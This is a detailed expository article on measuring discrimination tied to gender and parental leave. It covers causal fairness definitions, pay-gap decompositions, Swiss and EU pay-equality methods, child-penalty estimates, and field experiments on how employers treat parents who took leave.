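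Suppose a firm refuses the bonus to anyone who took the women-only leave. We know from the record of a woman who took it that she takes the leave if she is entitled to it. If she had been a man, she would not have been entitled to it, so she would have got the bonus. The leave penalty is therefore counterfactually unfair to her.

It is also unfair to every man at the firm, in a technical sense. A man's record does not show whether he would have taken the leave if he had been a woman. But if men would then have taken it as often as the firm's women do, each man would have had a 10% chance of losing the bonus as a woman, and he has no chance of losing it as a man. The definition, like those based on reasons, applies regardless of who benefits.

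This method never produces a man on leave, because its equation for leave excludes men. If the law changed so that some men could take leave, a leave penalty would no longer be proxy discrimination under Sonna and Grastien's definition. It would still be unfair under the counterfactual definition for as long as gender affects who takes leave, as it does in Austria and Japan as well as at this firm.

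*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) emphasises that an analyst has to choose a hypothetical world before doing the calculation. The male version of a woman on leave might be a father who stays at work, a father who would have stayed at home if he could, or a man without children.

Kusner and colleagues prove that a decision is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that gender does not influence, either directly or through other variables. A bonus for meeting the year's goals does not satisfy this condition if gender influences who takes leave and people who are away for three months tend to miss their goals. The firm could instead set goals in proportion to the months each person worked. If leave affects results only by shortening the working year, and gender affects results only through leave, this bonus would be counterfactually fair.

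A fair rule may have to use the protected attribute. In an example by Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars without recording race overcharges this group. If the relationships are linear, an insurer that uses both colour and race can measure aggression by subtracting the part of the preference that comes from race. Two people of different races with the same car would pay different premiums. This rule fails the unawareness test but is counterfactually fair.

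Researchers disagree about how much counterfactual fairness adds to demographic parity, the simpler requirement that groups succeed at equal rates. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that any counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial modification. The title of a later paper, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), states the opposing view.

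The leave case suggests that the modification matters. Suppose the firm pays bonuses to the 90 women who did not take leave and to 90 men chosen at random. Women and men then receive bonuses at the same rate, but a woman who took the leave has no chance of a bonus and would have had a 90% chance as a man. According to *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), counterfactual fairness amounts, under certain assumptions, to parity among people who share the same background traits. Here that would mean equal bonus rates for women and men among employees who would take the leave if they could. The firm cannot check this because it does not know which men would take the leave.

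### Protecting everything downstream of gender

Cooper and Bousdira adapt counterfactual fairness to their logical approach, which uses no probabilities. A decision rule satisfies their "fairness through causal independence" if one can write it as a function of variables that no chain of arrows connects to a protected attribute. In effect, this protects everything downstream of gender, including leave. The leave penalty therefore fails this test, although it is universally fair when only gender is protected.

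An auditor who protects maternity leave need not protect employment as well, because arrows run from gender to leave and from employment to leave, but none runs from gender to employment.

That result depends on the graph having no arrow from gender to employment, which is questionable. In Japan, some women resign before giving birth, and an analyst who adds the arrow for this reason would have to protect employment too. In a realistic graph of working life, gender may influence nearly everything an employer looks at. Cooper and Bousdira acknowledge that some of these influences may be acceptable and leave it to experts in each field to say which.

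### Resolving variables and proxies

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) let the analyst label a variable "resolving" if gender influences it in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. A decision shows "unresolved discrimination" if some path of arrows in the causal graph leads from gender to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

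The standard illustration is admission to the University of California, Berkeley, which in the 1970s admitted men at a higher rate than women. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and within departments they did slightly better than men. Plečko and Bareinboim reproduce the overall gap of 14 points with a simple model in which 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments and the rest to arts departments. Science departments admit 80% of applicants, and arts departments admit 10%. Gender has no direct effect on admission in this model, so the gap is the difference between men's and women's rates of applying to science multiplied by the difference between the departments' admission rates, or 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. A university that ignored departments and favoured men by 14 points would have the same overall gap. If department choice is a resolving variable, only the university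 that favours men discriminates.

Kilbertus and colleagues also let the analyst label variables as proxies. They use the word more narrowly than others in this subject do. For them, a proxy is a variable, such as a first name, that gender influences and that the analyst thinks should not affect the decision. A decision shows proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to a different value would change the distribution of outcomes.

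A sceptical analyst objects to every path from gender unless it is justified by a resolving variable, while a benevolent analyst accepts every path unless it runs through a proxy. If a firm refuses the bonus to anyone who took leave, whether each analyst objects depends on whether leave is labelled a resolving variable, a proxy or neither.

| Label for leave | Unresolved discrimination | Proxy discrimination |
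|---|---|---|
| Resolving variable | No | No |
| No label | Yes | No |
| Proxy | Yes | Yes |

The graph, the rule and the employees are the same in all three rows. Statistics would not help the analyst choose the label, and even after that choice they may not be enough to detect discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the data can always detect unresolved discrimination, because two different graphs can produce identical data. Their proof relies on influences that cancel out exactly. Exact cancellation is rare in nature, but Kilbertus and colleagues argue that people who design prediction programs can easily create it.

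The test for proxy discrimination also involves men on leave, who don't appear in the firm's past decisions. It compares outcomes when everyone takes leave with outcomes when nobody does, and half the people in the first scenario would be men.

### Allowing some paths and not others

Labelling whole variables can be too crude. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* treats discrimination as the effect of a protected attribute along "disallowed" paths, and calls the choice of paths a "domain specific issue". A path from gender through a physical fitness test to a hiring decision may be acceptable for a construction job but discriminatory for an accounting job. At the firm with the ten-point gap, discrimination amounts to five points if the path through leave is allowed and ten if it isn't.

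An indirect effect can combine acceptable and unacceptable influences, so separating it from the direct effect does not settle whether it is discriminatory. In the hiring example of the *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), gender affects the decision through education and through hobbies. The survey treats the path through education as fair, but not the one through hobbies.

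Someone also has to decide how large an effect must be to count as discrimination. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) sets a threshold that the effect along each kind of path must exceed. With a threshold of five points, neither five-point half of the ten-point gap would count.

Nabi and Shpitser remove a disallowed effect by looking for a "fair world", a probability distribution that is as close as possible to the real one but in which the effect is zero or within agreed limits. They then make predictions from this distribution. If the data do not determine the effect, they think it is better to admit failure than to apply an improvised correction that might preserve the discrimination.

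An employer might say that the bonus rewards only results, and that leave matters only because people who are away achieve less. An analyst who accepts this would allow the path from gender through leave and results to the bonus, but not the path from leave directly to the bonus. To separate the two, the analyst must imagine an employee whose results reflect the leave she took as a woman, but whose manager responds as if she had taken the leave she would have taken as a man. Pearl uses a graph of this shape to show that some path-specific effects cannot be calculated even without hidden common causes, because the calculation would require knowing the leave the same person would take as a woman and as a man.

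*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) reaches a similar limit. It presents a tool that removes selected effects from generated text, such as invented profiles of job applicants. A user might remove the direct effect of sex on salary but keep the effect that runs through education. The tool can calculate the permitted effects if, for each variable on the permitted list, the list also includes everything that gender influences and that directly influences that variable. Permitting results but not leave does not meet this condition, so it requires further assumptions.

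The strict constraint that no man can take the leave causes problems elsewhere, but it helps here because it means that anyone, had they been a man, would have taken none. The analyst can then measure the effect along the disallowed path by comparing women who took the leave with women who achieved the same results without it, provided the two groups don't differ in any other way.

### How much may pass along a permitted path

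Even if a decision may take leave into account, it should not give leave more weight than its relevance justifies. In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) warn that a "fair" path can carry other kinds of discrimination if its influence has no limit. In their example, loan officers charge some applicants more because of race. A program trained on these decisions without the race column reproduces part of the racial difference through the applicant's postcode.

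The same thing happens at the firm with the ten-point gap. A program trained on past bonuses with leave as its only input predicts a bonus with probability 0.776 for people without leave, which is the average for the 100 men and 90 women in that group, and 0.25 for people with leave. Taking leave now lowers the predicted probability by 52.6 points, whereas it lowered women's actual probability by 50. Deleting the gender column therefore removes the direct effect of 5 points but raises the effect through leave from 5 points to about 5.3. The increase is small because few people took leave.

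*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) proposes that if a path falls under "business necessity", the legal idea that an employer may use a criterion the job requires, the effect of gender along it must be the same in the predictions as in the real outcomes. Along any other path, the effect in the predictions must be zero. If the path through leave counts as business necessity, a program that predicts next year's sales could mark down employees who took leave by as much as their sales really fall, but no more.

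A cut-off can make the effect of leave on a bonus larger than its effect on the predicted score. If leave lowers an employee's predicted chance of success from 0.52 to 0.48 and the firm pays a bonus only to employees above 0.50, the employee loses the whole bonus over a difference of four percentage points. *Mind the Gap* (2024) therefore distinguishes weak business necessity, which permits the effect on the score but not the further effect of the cut-off, from strong business necessity, which permits both.

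### Where the graph comes from

All these methods need a graph, and data alone rarely settle which graph is right. *Causal Humility* (2026) reports the results of applying three graph-learning algorithms to the Adult census data. PC found several paths of arrows from sex to salary, while FCI left most of the relevant relationships unresolved. Unlike FCI, PC assumes that no hidden variable influences two of the recorded ones, so an auditor who reports only PC's graph is relying on that assumption as well as on the data.

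*FairPFN* (2025) presents a neural network that reduces the causal influence of a protected attribute without requiring a causal graph from the user. The paper leaves the removal of effects along particular paths to future work. A firm that is allowed to consider leave but not gender would need that feature.

Even with an agreed graph, the result of an audit can depend on how the paths are classified. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built 60,884 artificial CVs for five occupations from US population statistics and had language models, some of which also read images, score them. They counted education and years of experience as business necessity, and names and addresses as proxies. In 6 of their 120 evaluations, direct and indirect effects cancelled out, so comparing average scores would have detected neither.

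The researchers still found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 evaluations where the CV did not state or show the applicant's gender or race. Gender can affect the score of such a CV only through something else on the page, so "direct" here means that the effect does not pass through the mediators as the researchers recorded them. They had merged some detailed categories to make the estimates stable. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o mini, are well behind those now in use, so the counts are weak evidence about current systems.

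The choice to treat experience as a business necessity matters most for leave. A mother who spent two years at home has two years less experience than a colleague who did not, and the audit counts any resulting loss of points as legitimate. Another auditor could use the same graph and scores but count that loss as discrimination because it penalizes her for taking leave. Yu and colleagues say their classification is only one option and that whether a path is fair is "ultimately a normative question".

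## Measuring pay gaps when career breaks are in the data

To find out whether women earn less than men "with the same characteristics", statistics offices and employers rarely draw causal graphs and usually fit a regression, an equation that predicts pay from facts such as education, age and type of job. They report how much of the difference between men's and women's pay the equation does not explain. In Switzerland this unexplained gap was 6.5% in 2024, an average of 640 francs a month, down from 7.0% in 2022, according to Le News' *Switzerland's gender pay gap shrinks to its lowest ever* (2026). It may include discrimination, but also differences in productivity, bargaining, management experience and anything else missing from the data.

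Controlling for an attribute means comparing only people with the same value of it. Time on leave, lost experience and part-time work are mediators, so controlling for them removes the part of the pay gap that arises through them, whether or not the employer had a good reason to pay less for them. Without these controls, the measured gap combines that part with unequal treatment of men and women who have the same record.

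### Splitting the gap in two

The economists Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca each published a way of splitting a pay gap in 1973. As Strittmatter and Wunsch (2021) point out in *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data*, the vast majority of studies still use a simple version of it. The analyst fits one equation to men's pay, *Y* = *α*ₘ + *β*ₘ*X*, and another to women's, *Y* = *α*𝓌 + *β*𝓌*X*, where *X* stands for the characteristics that affect pay. Writing a bar for an average, the gap is

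*Ȳ*ₘ − *Ȳ*𝓌 = (*X̄*ₘ − *X̄*𝓌)*β*ₘ + [(*α*ₘ − *α*𝓌) + *X̄*𝓌(*β*ₘ − *β*𝓌)].

The term outside the square brackets is the explained gap, which arises because men and women have different characteristics. The part inside the brackets is the unexplained gap, which arises because men and women are paid differently for the same characteristics.

Suppose a company pays men €3,000 a month plus €100 for each year of experience, and women €2,900 plus €90 for each year. The men have ten years of experience on average and the women eight, because some of them spent time at home with children. Men then earn €4,000 on average and women €3,620, a gap of €380.

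explained = (10 − 8) × 100 = €200

unexplained = (3,000 − 2,900) + 8 × (100 − 90) = €180

If the analyst values the two missing years at the women's rate instead, the explained part is €180 and the unexplained part €200. This is the same choice as that between the two orders of decomposition in a causal analysis. If the analyst leaves experience out, the whole €380 is unexplained.

None of these figures directly measures discrimination. If the company refused mothers the shorter hours they needed to come back sooner, it helped cause the loss of experience that now statistically accounts for part of the gap. Controlling for experience can also bias the estimate. If only the most ambitious mothers return quickly, a comparison at equal experience compares unusually ambitious women with ordinary men and understates any real penalty for women.

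Part-time work raises the same difficulty. In the Swiss private sector in 2016, 41% of women and 85% of men worked full-time. Swiss case law forbids paying part-timers less per hour than full-timers, according to the Swiss government (Bundesrat) report *Überprüfung der statistischen Methoden des Bundes betreffend die Lohngleichheit* (2015). If a company did so anyway, an analyst who controlled for part-time work would count the unlawful difference as part of the explained pay gap.

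### Women and men without a counterpart

The men's equation predicts a wage for every woman, even if no man resembles her. Ñopo (2008) offers an alternative in *Matching as a Tool to Decompose Wage Gaps*. It matches women with men who have exactly the same recorded characteristics and sets aside everyone who has no match. The gap then has four parts:

- Δ₀ is the gap between matched women and matched men, after weighting the men so that their characteristics are as common as they are among the women. It is the unexplained part.
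- Δ*ₓ* arises because some characteristics are more common among matched men than among matched women.
- Δₘ is the share of men without a match, multiplied by how much more they earn than matched men.
- Δ𝓌 is the share of women without a match, multiplied by how much less they earn than matched women.

At the firm with the ten-point gap in bonuses, an analyst who matches on leave finds no male counterpart for the ten women who took it. Every man can be matched to a woman who took no leave, so Δₘ and Δ*ₓ* are zero. The unexplained part is the gap in the chance of a bonus between men and women without leave, 80 − 75 = 5 points. The unmatched women, whose chance was 25%, account for the other 0.1 × (75 − 25) = 5 points. The causal decomposition that could be computed for this firm gives the same split.

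In *The Gender Wage Gap in Peru 1986-2000*, Ñopo (2004) applied the method to household surveys from Lima. On average, men earned 45% more per hour than women. Although the main comparison used only age, education, marital status and whether a worker was born in Lima, 30% of the women and 23% of the men had no counterpart. The unmatched men earned considerably more than other men.

Of the 45 percentage points, Ñopo attributes 11 to people without a counterpart and 6 to differences in how common each characteristic was among the rest. The other 28 are unexplained. Strittmatter and Wunsch describe the first figure as 11% of the gap, but it is 11 points out of 45, or about a quarter. The standard error of the unexplained part is 1.89 points, which implies a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 32%. (The range that Ñopo labels a 99% interval, 24.9% to 31.1%, is only as wide as a 90% one.)

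When Ñopo also controlled for features of the job, such as occupation, firm size and whether the job was formal, the unexplained gap was still about 25%. Across almost all the combinations of characteristics, Δ₀ and Δₘ together made up more than 80% of the gap. Ñopo suggests reading Δ₀ as a sign of unequal pay and Δₘ as a sign of unequal access to well-paid combinations of characteristics, such as a high level of education with more than ten years in management. Both readings are loose because the surveys leave out much that affects pay. But the distinction is useful for studying career breaks, because an employer can pay women and men in the same post equally and still keep mothers out of the best posts.

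### How much the Swiss estimates depend on method

Strittmatter and Wunsch tested how much the choice of method matters when the list of characteristics stays the same. They used the 2016 wave of a compulsory Swiss survey of about 37,000 public and private establishments, many of which report directly from their payroll systems. After dropping people under 20 or over 59, very short part-time jobs and a few sectors with almost no women or almost no men, they had 1,132,042 employees in the private sector and 405,448 in the public sector. For each of these two sectors, they combined five standards of comparability, six estimation methods and three ways of building the equations, which gave 180 estimates in total.

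Every woman in the private sector had a male counterpart of similar age with the same education and level of management. Matching on the other seven of the ten characteristics that best predict men's pay as well left 55% of these women without a counterpart, and matching on every recorded characteristic left 89% without one. In the public sector, which has a narrower range of jobs, the figures were still 32% and 70%.

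The estimates fell as the comparison became stricter. In the private sector, exact matching on three characteristics left an unexplained gap of 13.4%, and exact matching on all the characteristics left 4.2%. As a compromise, Strittmatter and Wunsch recommend matching exactly on the most important characteristics and then pairing people who are similar on the rest.

| Sector | Raw gap | Unexplained, usual Oaxaca-Blinder | Unexplained, recommended matching | Women excluded as not comparable |
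|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 18.6% | 7.7% | 6.0% | 39% |
| Public | 13.9% | 6.4% | 3.2% | 20% |

Much of the "unexplained" gap in the public sector came from fitting one simple equation to very different jobs. Excluding women without a counterpart lowered the Oaxaca-Blinder estimate by only 4%. Making the equation more flexible, for instance by letting education raise pay more in some occupations than in others, lowered it by another 19%. Switching to matching lowered it by a further 26%.

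*Study on the Confederation's statistical analyses concerning wage equality* (Felfe, Trageser and Iten, 2015) had earlier supported the same conclusion. It compared three methods on the 2008, 2010 and 2012 waves of the survey. All three left an unexplained pay gap of at least 7.6%, but the method that most carefully compared similar men and women gave a figure 2 to 2.5 percentage points lower than the usual method.

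The smaller figures cover fewer women, so they are not simply better estimates of the same gap. The 6.0% applies only to the 61% of women in the private sector who have a counterpart, and Strittmatter and Wunsch stress that nothing is known about unequal pay among the others. The women excluded by stricter standards differ from the rest mainly in occupation, management position, employer size and part-time work. Since many mothers work part-time, a strict comparison probably excludes many of the women whose careers changed most after a birth.

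The survey also doesn't record whether employees have children or how many years they have actually worked. It records age, education and years with the current employer. A woman who spent five years at home therefore looks the same in the data as a man of her age who never stopped working, and the pay she lost because of her break may be counted in the unexplained gap. Strittmatter and Wunsch conclude that this missing information makes their figures overstate violations of equal pay for equal work.

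### Potential and actual experience in Logib

Switzerland's official test for employers makes this substitution deliberately. Logib is a free online tool with which employers can check their own pay. The version for firms with at least 50 employees fits a single equation to everybody's pay, according to the Federal Office for Gender Equality's *Methodological approach of Logib Modules 1 and 2* (2024):

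ln(pay) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ training + *β*₂ experience + *β*₃ experience² + *β*₄ years of service + *β*₅ job requirements + *β*₆ position + *β*₇ woman + error.

The tool first converts all pay to a full-time equivalent. The coefficient *β*₇ measures how much less women earn than men when the other variables in the equation are equal. An employer exceeds the limit if the gap is above 5% by more than chance can explain. The voluntary target is 2.5%.

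"Experience" here means potential experience, which is age minus years of training minus six. A 40-year-old with 15 years of training has 19 years of potential experience, even if she spent four of those years looking after children. Years of service can still reflect some of the effect of a break. A woman who resigned after a birth and later joined another firm has fewer years of service than a man of her age who stayed at the same firm.

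Suppose the company in the earlier example abolishes its lower rates for women and pays everybody €3,000 plus €100 for each year actually worked. Women have still worked two years less than men on average, so they earn an average of €3,800, which is 5% below the men's €4,000. If the two groups have the same potential experience and the same values for the other variables in Logib's equation, the tool will attribute this gap to gender. The company would then be right at the limit, even though its pay scale treats men and women with the same work history alike.

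This choice was controversial. In 2014 the lower house of parliament asked the government to consider adding actual experience, language skills, further training and management experience. Felfe and colleagues advised against adding any of them to Logib. They argued that any relevant factor is useful for explaining a pay gap, but only factors free of discrimination should count when justifying it. They recommended looking into whether official registers could supply people's actual experience for the national statistics, which are meant to explain the gap.

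The Bundesrat's report rates the explanatory value of actual experience as very high, but it was excluded because employers would have to collect details of previous jobs and decide which interruptions to count. They might treat a man's military service more favourably than a woman's years at home with children, or discount her part-time work because she was also raising a family. Potential experience avoids these judgements, but only by assuming that everyone has had an unbroken career.

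The 5% limit allows for legitimate differences that the equation omits. Felfe and colleagues found no scientific basis for that number and relied on the experience of auditors and companies. The limit may be lenient for one firm and strict for another, depending on how long their female employees have been away from work.

Logib's treatment of position is less cautious. Felfe and colleagues consider an employee's rank a suitable control, but an employer may pass over women for promotion after they return from leave. Logib would then compare these women with men in the same lower posts and could find no gap. It is designed to detect unequal pay within a level of the hierarchy, so it can miss a penalty for leave when the penalty is a lost promotion.

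### Pay rises missed during leave

The European Union, to which Switzerland doesn't belong, relies less on regression. Its Pay Transparency Directive sets minimum requirements for the whole Union on pay for equal work or work of equal value (European Parliament, 2023). Employers with 100 or more employees must report their pay gaps, and a gap of 5% can lead to a joint pay assessment with the workers' representatives, according to AGG Kit's *EU Pay Transparency Directive (2023/970)*.

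The assessment compares the average pay of women and men in each category of workers, and any difference then needs objective, gender-neutral reasons. In the original example, with lower rates for women, the gap between the averages is 9.5%. If the employer may cite actual experience as a reason, the unexplained gap falls to €180, or 4.7% of the €3,800 that men with the women's experience would earn. The outcome therefore depends on whether experience is an acceptable reason. The employer and the workers' representatives have to discuss this openly, whereas in a regression the person who chooses the variables has already decided it.

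In Principle's *Pay Transparency Directive* explains that the assessment must also cover improvements in a category's pay that happened while employees were on maternity, paternity, parental or carers' leave. It must state what proportion of these women and of these men benefited from the improvement after they returned. This doesn't require an estimate of what experience is worth, because payroll records show whether an employee missed, for example, a general 3% rise while she was away.

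Comparing women and men who return from leave could still mislead. If ten women and one man return and none of them gets the rise, the proportion who get it is 0% for both sexes, even though ten of the eleven people who lost money are women. Analysts also need to compare those who returned with colleagues who never left.

Member states had until 7 June 2026 to pass laws implementing the directive, according to Mondaq. A directive takes effect mainly through such laws, so an employer's duties depend on whether its country has passed them and in what form.

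### What a child does to earnings

In Ñopo's data from Lima, the unexplained pay gap among married workers was indistinguishable from zero below the age of 33 and clearly positive above it. This is consistent with a loss of pay after childbirth, but the comparison does not include information on children. Research on the "child penalty" measures the effect of parenthood directly by following the earnings of mothers and fathers before and after their first child.

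Analysts usually fit a separate equation for each sex, predicting earnings from age, calendar year and the number of years before or after the first birth. They then remove the effect of the birth to estimate what each person would have earned without children, and express the loss as a percentage of that amount. The child penalty is the mothers' percentage loss minus the fathers'.

Leventer (2026) shows in *Identification of Child Penalties* that the usual estimate of the penalty can be badly wrong. The method has to compare parents with people of the same sex who have not yet had a child, but those who wait tend to have better qualifications and faster-growing earnings. The comparison therefore overstates what early parents would have earned without a child. Among Israelis who had their first child at 26, the corrected penalty five years later was 24% to 51% larger than the usual estimate,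 a range that depends on an assumption about how much fathers lose.

Leventer proposes measuring how parenthood changes the ratio of women's earnings to men's. Suppose that without children, women would earn 80% as much as men, and that having a child reduces women's earnings by half and men's by a tenth. The conventional penalty, which is the difference between these two reductions, is 40 percentage points. The ratio falls by 36 points, from 80% to about 44% (80% × 0.5 / 0.9). Women with children therefore earn 56% less than men with children, instead of 20% less, so parenthood accounts for about 64% of the gap.

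In Israeli tax records covering 374,000 mothers and 320,000 fathers, this share was 84% in the year of the birth for parents who had their first child at 26, and 59% for those who had it at 30. Leventer excluded Arab and ultra-Orthodox Israelis, whose family and working lives follow different patterns. The estimates still assume that the method misjudges what women and men would have earned without children by the same percentage.

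These shares are much larger than any unexplained gap in hourly pay because they are based on annual earnings, which fall when a mother is on leave, works fewer hours or stops working, as well as when her employer pays her less for the same work. A child penalty is therefore close to a total effect of parenthood, including the effects through every mediator.

It also combines the physical effects of giving birth with the social role of a mother. Adoptive mothers have the role without the birth, and in female couples usually only one partner gives birth. Andresen and Nix used both groups to separate the two effects in a 2022 study of Norwegian couples. They found that adoptive mothers with male partners lost about as much in the long run as mothers who gave birth, and that in female couples the birth mother's larger initial loss faded. Recovery from birth can hardly explain a lasting loss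 among women who did not give birth, so the division of work between men and women is the likelier cause. However, adoptive parents and female couples are small and unusual groups. Adoptive mothers also take leave, so the comparison does not show how much of the loss comes from the mother's absence and how much from her employer's reaction to it.

Some of the pay gap exists before women have children. According to Swissinfo, the sociologists Benita Combet and Daniel Oesch found that Swiss women earn 4–5% less than men at the start of their careers, and that education, experience and type of job do not explain the difference. Leave could still affect these women's pay if employers expect them to take it.

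In *Who Benefits?*, McGrew and Rodgers (2025) describe evidence from Sweden, where, after an extension of parental leave, each full-time worker who took the longer leave cost her employer an average of 60% of her salary in extra wages. In industries more exposed to the reform, women of childbearing age had lower starting wages and were less likely to be hired or promoted. A woman in such an industry can lose pay because of leave she never takes. Her loss would remain in the unexplained gap even after controlling for the leave each employee has taken.

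## Experiments that vary gender and leave separately

If hardly any fathers have taken a year of leave, pay records contain little evidence of how employers treat those who have. Experimenters avoid this problem by inventing applicants. They write a CV, make a version for each combination of gender and leave, and send the versions at random to employers with real vacancies, volunteers who play the recruiter, or a computer program. Leave is then equally common among the invented men and women, who also have the same skills.

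The simplest experiment of this kind is a 2-by-2 design with four CVs. Suppose employers respond as follows.

| Share invited to an interview | No leave | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 30% | 20% |
| Woman | 30% | 20% |

Each column compares a man and a woman with the same record. Each row shows the penalty for leave, which is 10 percentage points for both the man and the woman. If the two penalties differed, statisticians would say that gender and leave interact. The top right cell is for a man on leave, a case that did not appear in the records of the firm with the ten-point gap.

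These employers treat men and women with matching CVs alike. But suppose that among real applicants, 40% of mothers and 5% of fathers have taken leave. The employers will invite 0.60 × 30 + 0.40 × 20 = 26% of the mothers and 0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 20 = 29.5% of the fathers. The gap of 3.5 points is the 10-point penalty for leave multiplied by the 35-point difference in the share who have taken it. In causal terms, leave mediates the whole gap, and the direct effect of gender is zero.

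Averages can also hide unequal treatment. If the penalty were 20 points for fathers and still 10 for mothers, employers would invite 29% of the fathers, and the gap would shrink to 3 points. The two groups would look more equal because employers were treating fathers who took leave worse than mothers with the same CV.

### Applicants who cannot exist

Real-world constraints limit which applicants an experimenter can invent. For *Parental Leave and Discrimination in the Labor Market*, Schmieder, Weichselbaumer and colleagues (2024) sent one application to each of 8,244 German employers between September 2019 and July 2021. All the applicants had a job and a child born in 2016. The fathers had taken no leave, two months or twelve months. The mothers had taken two or twelve months, and none could be presented as having taken no leave because Germany requires women to stop work for eight weeks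 after a birth. The experiment can therefore compare mothers with fathers only at two and twelve months of leave.

Leave also has a fixed relationship to age and experience. Someone who spends a year at home ends up either a year older than a colleague with the same experience or a year less experienced than a colleague of the same age. Schmieder and colleagues kept experience equal and made the applicants with twelve months' leave a year older. A one-year age difference probably matters little to employers when applicants are in their late twenties, but no design could have varied leave while holding both age and experience equal.

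Parental leave implies having a child, so a comparison with an applicant who mentions no children measures the effects of leave and parenthood together. Parenthood can have an effect of its own. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Getting a Job*, Correll, Benard and Paik (2007) showed participants pairs of equally qualified applicants of the same gender, only one of whom was a parent. Participants rated mothers as less competent than women without children and recommended lower starting salaries for them. They did not penalise fathers and sometimes favoured them. The researchers also sent applications to real employers and again found discrimination against mothers but not fathers. Employers called back women without children twice as often as mothers, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Prof Mothers Penalized* (2006).

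Fathers sometimes face a parenthood penalty too. In Stefanova and Latu's *Navigating the leaky pipeline* (2022), 112 academics judged fictional candidates for an assistant professorship and were less willing to recommend parents, whether mothers or fathers. An experiment on leave can remove this effect by making every applicant a parent, as Schmieder and colleagues did.

### Time away from work and the reason for it

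*Stay at home parents face a big job market penalty* (Weisshaar, 2018) reports an American experiment that also made every applicant a parent. Weisshaar applied to 3,374 job openings in 50 cities. Some applicants had worked without a break, some had lost their last job, and some had left a job to look after their children. The last two groups had been out of work for 18 months. The table shows the share of applicants whom employers contacted for an interview or more information.

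| Applicant | Employed | Unemployed after a layoff | At home with children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 15.3% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Father | 14.6% | 8.8% | 5.4% |

The middle column separates the effect of being out of work from the effect of the reason for it. For mothers, unemployment lowered the callback rate by 5.6 points, and having stayed at home with children lowered it by another 4.8. For fathers, the two drops were 5.8 and 3.4 points. In a follow-up survey, respondents rated both groups of applicants without jobs as less capable than employed applicants. They also considered stay-at-home parents less reliable and much less committed to work than unemployed applicants.

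The total penalties, 10.4 points for mothers and 9.2 for fathers, are close to the equal penalty in the invented example. If 40% of mothers and 5% of fathers had stayed at home, and the rest had worked without a break, then at Weisshaar's rates 11.1% of mothers and 14.1% of fathers would get callbacks. Fathers would be three points ahead even though employed mothers did slightly better than employed fathers.

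The near-equality between employed mothers and fathers is an average over very different cities. In cities with many job seekers (7%), Weisshaar's model predicts a callback rate of 15.7% for employed fathers and 7.9% for employed mothers. She suggests that employers with many applicants can act on their preferences more easily.

Her figures do not apply directly to statutory leave, because the stay-at-home parents had resigned and were still out of work, while the German applicants had returned to work years before.

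Another experiment casts doubt on how much the reason for a gap matters. The economist Tomlin ran it with his students at a California university, which reports that all the applicants were new mothers (CSUCI, 2022). Those who said they had stayed at home and those with an unexplained gap were both about half as likely to get a response as those who had kept working. Other researchers had found a penalty of about the same size for unemployment. Mothers who had worked in childcare while raising their own children did no better, although they had no gap in employment. This suggests that employers object to time away from the field as well as time out of work. Because it included no fathers, the experiment cannot show whether they would have faced as large a penalty for a gap.

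### Whether leave costs fathers more

Schmieder and colleagues tested three occupations with different shares of women. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower each group's chance of an interview was than that of a father who took no leave.

| Applicant | Office clerk (79% women) | Industrial clerk (60% women) | Automotive technician (5% women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father, 2 months | +2.8 | −1.1 | −1.3 |
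| Father, 12 months | +2.5 | −1.5 | −5.2 |
| Mother, 2 months | +10.2 | +8.5 | −9.5 |
| Mother, 12 months | +11.6 | +4.8 | −12.0 |

Gender mattered more than leave in all three occupations. Employers preferred mothers for both kinds of clerical work and fathers for the technical job. The only sign of a penalty for a father's leave was the 5.2-point drop among technicians, an uncertain estimate with a margin of error of almost 6 points. The evidence is stronger when the researchers count every positive reply, including requests for more information. By that measure, the rate for technician fathers who had taken twelve months of leave was 7.9 points lower than for those without leave, a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

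Schmieder and colleagues conclude that only fathers in the male-dominated job face discrimination because of leave, but their results don't show that leave reduces these fathers' chances more than mothers'. Taking twelve months of leave instead of two lowered a father's chance of an interview by 3.9 percentage points and a mother's by 2.5. The difference of 1.4 points has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the penalty could be larger for either fathers or mothers.

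In some jobs, a long leave may even help mothers. Before the pandemic, employers looking for office clerks invited mothers with twelve months' leave about 7 percentage points more often than mothers with two months, though the estimate is imprecise. The advantage disappeared once the pandemic began. Schmieder and colleagues also describe an earlier German experiment by Lena Hipp, in which mothers fared better after a long leave than a short one, but the length of fathers' leave made no difference. Employers may have judged mothers harshly for returning to work quickly.

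There is more direct evidence from the United States that fathers face a larger penalty. Njoto, Cheong and colleagues (2025), in *Bias and Discrimination Against Women and Parents in Semi‐Automated Hiring Systems*, sent CVs to 211 job advertisements in a male-dominated, a female-dominated and a gender-balanced occupation. Men without leave fared best, followed by women without leave, mothers with an extended parental leave and fathers with such a leave. This order implies that gender and leave interact, with leave hurting men more than women.

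But 211 advertisements is a small sample for ranking four groups. With a response rate of about 20%, a comparison of two CV versions would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, even if every advertisement received both. The responses also reflect decisions by both screening software and recruiters, so they cannot be used to tell which of the two penalised leave.

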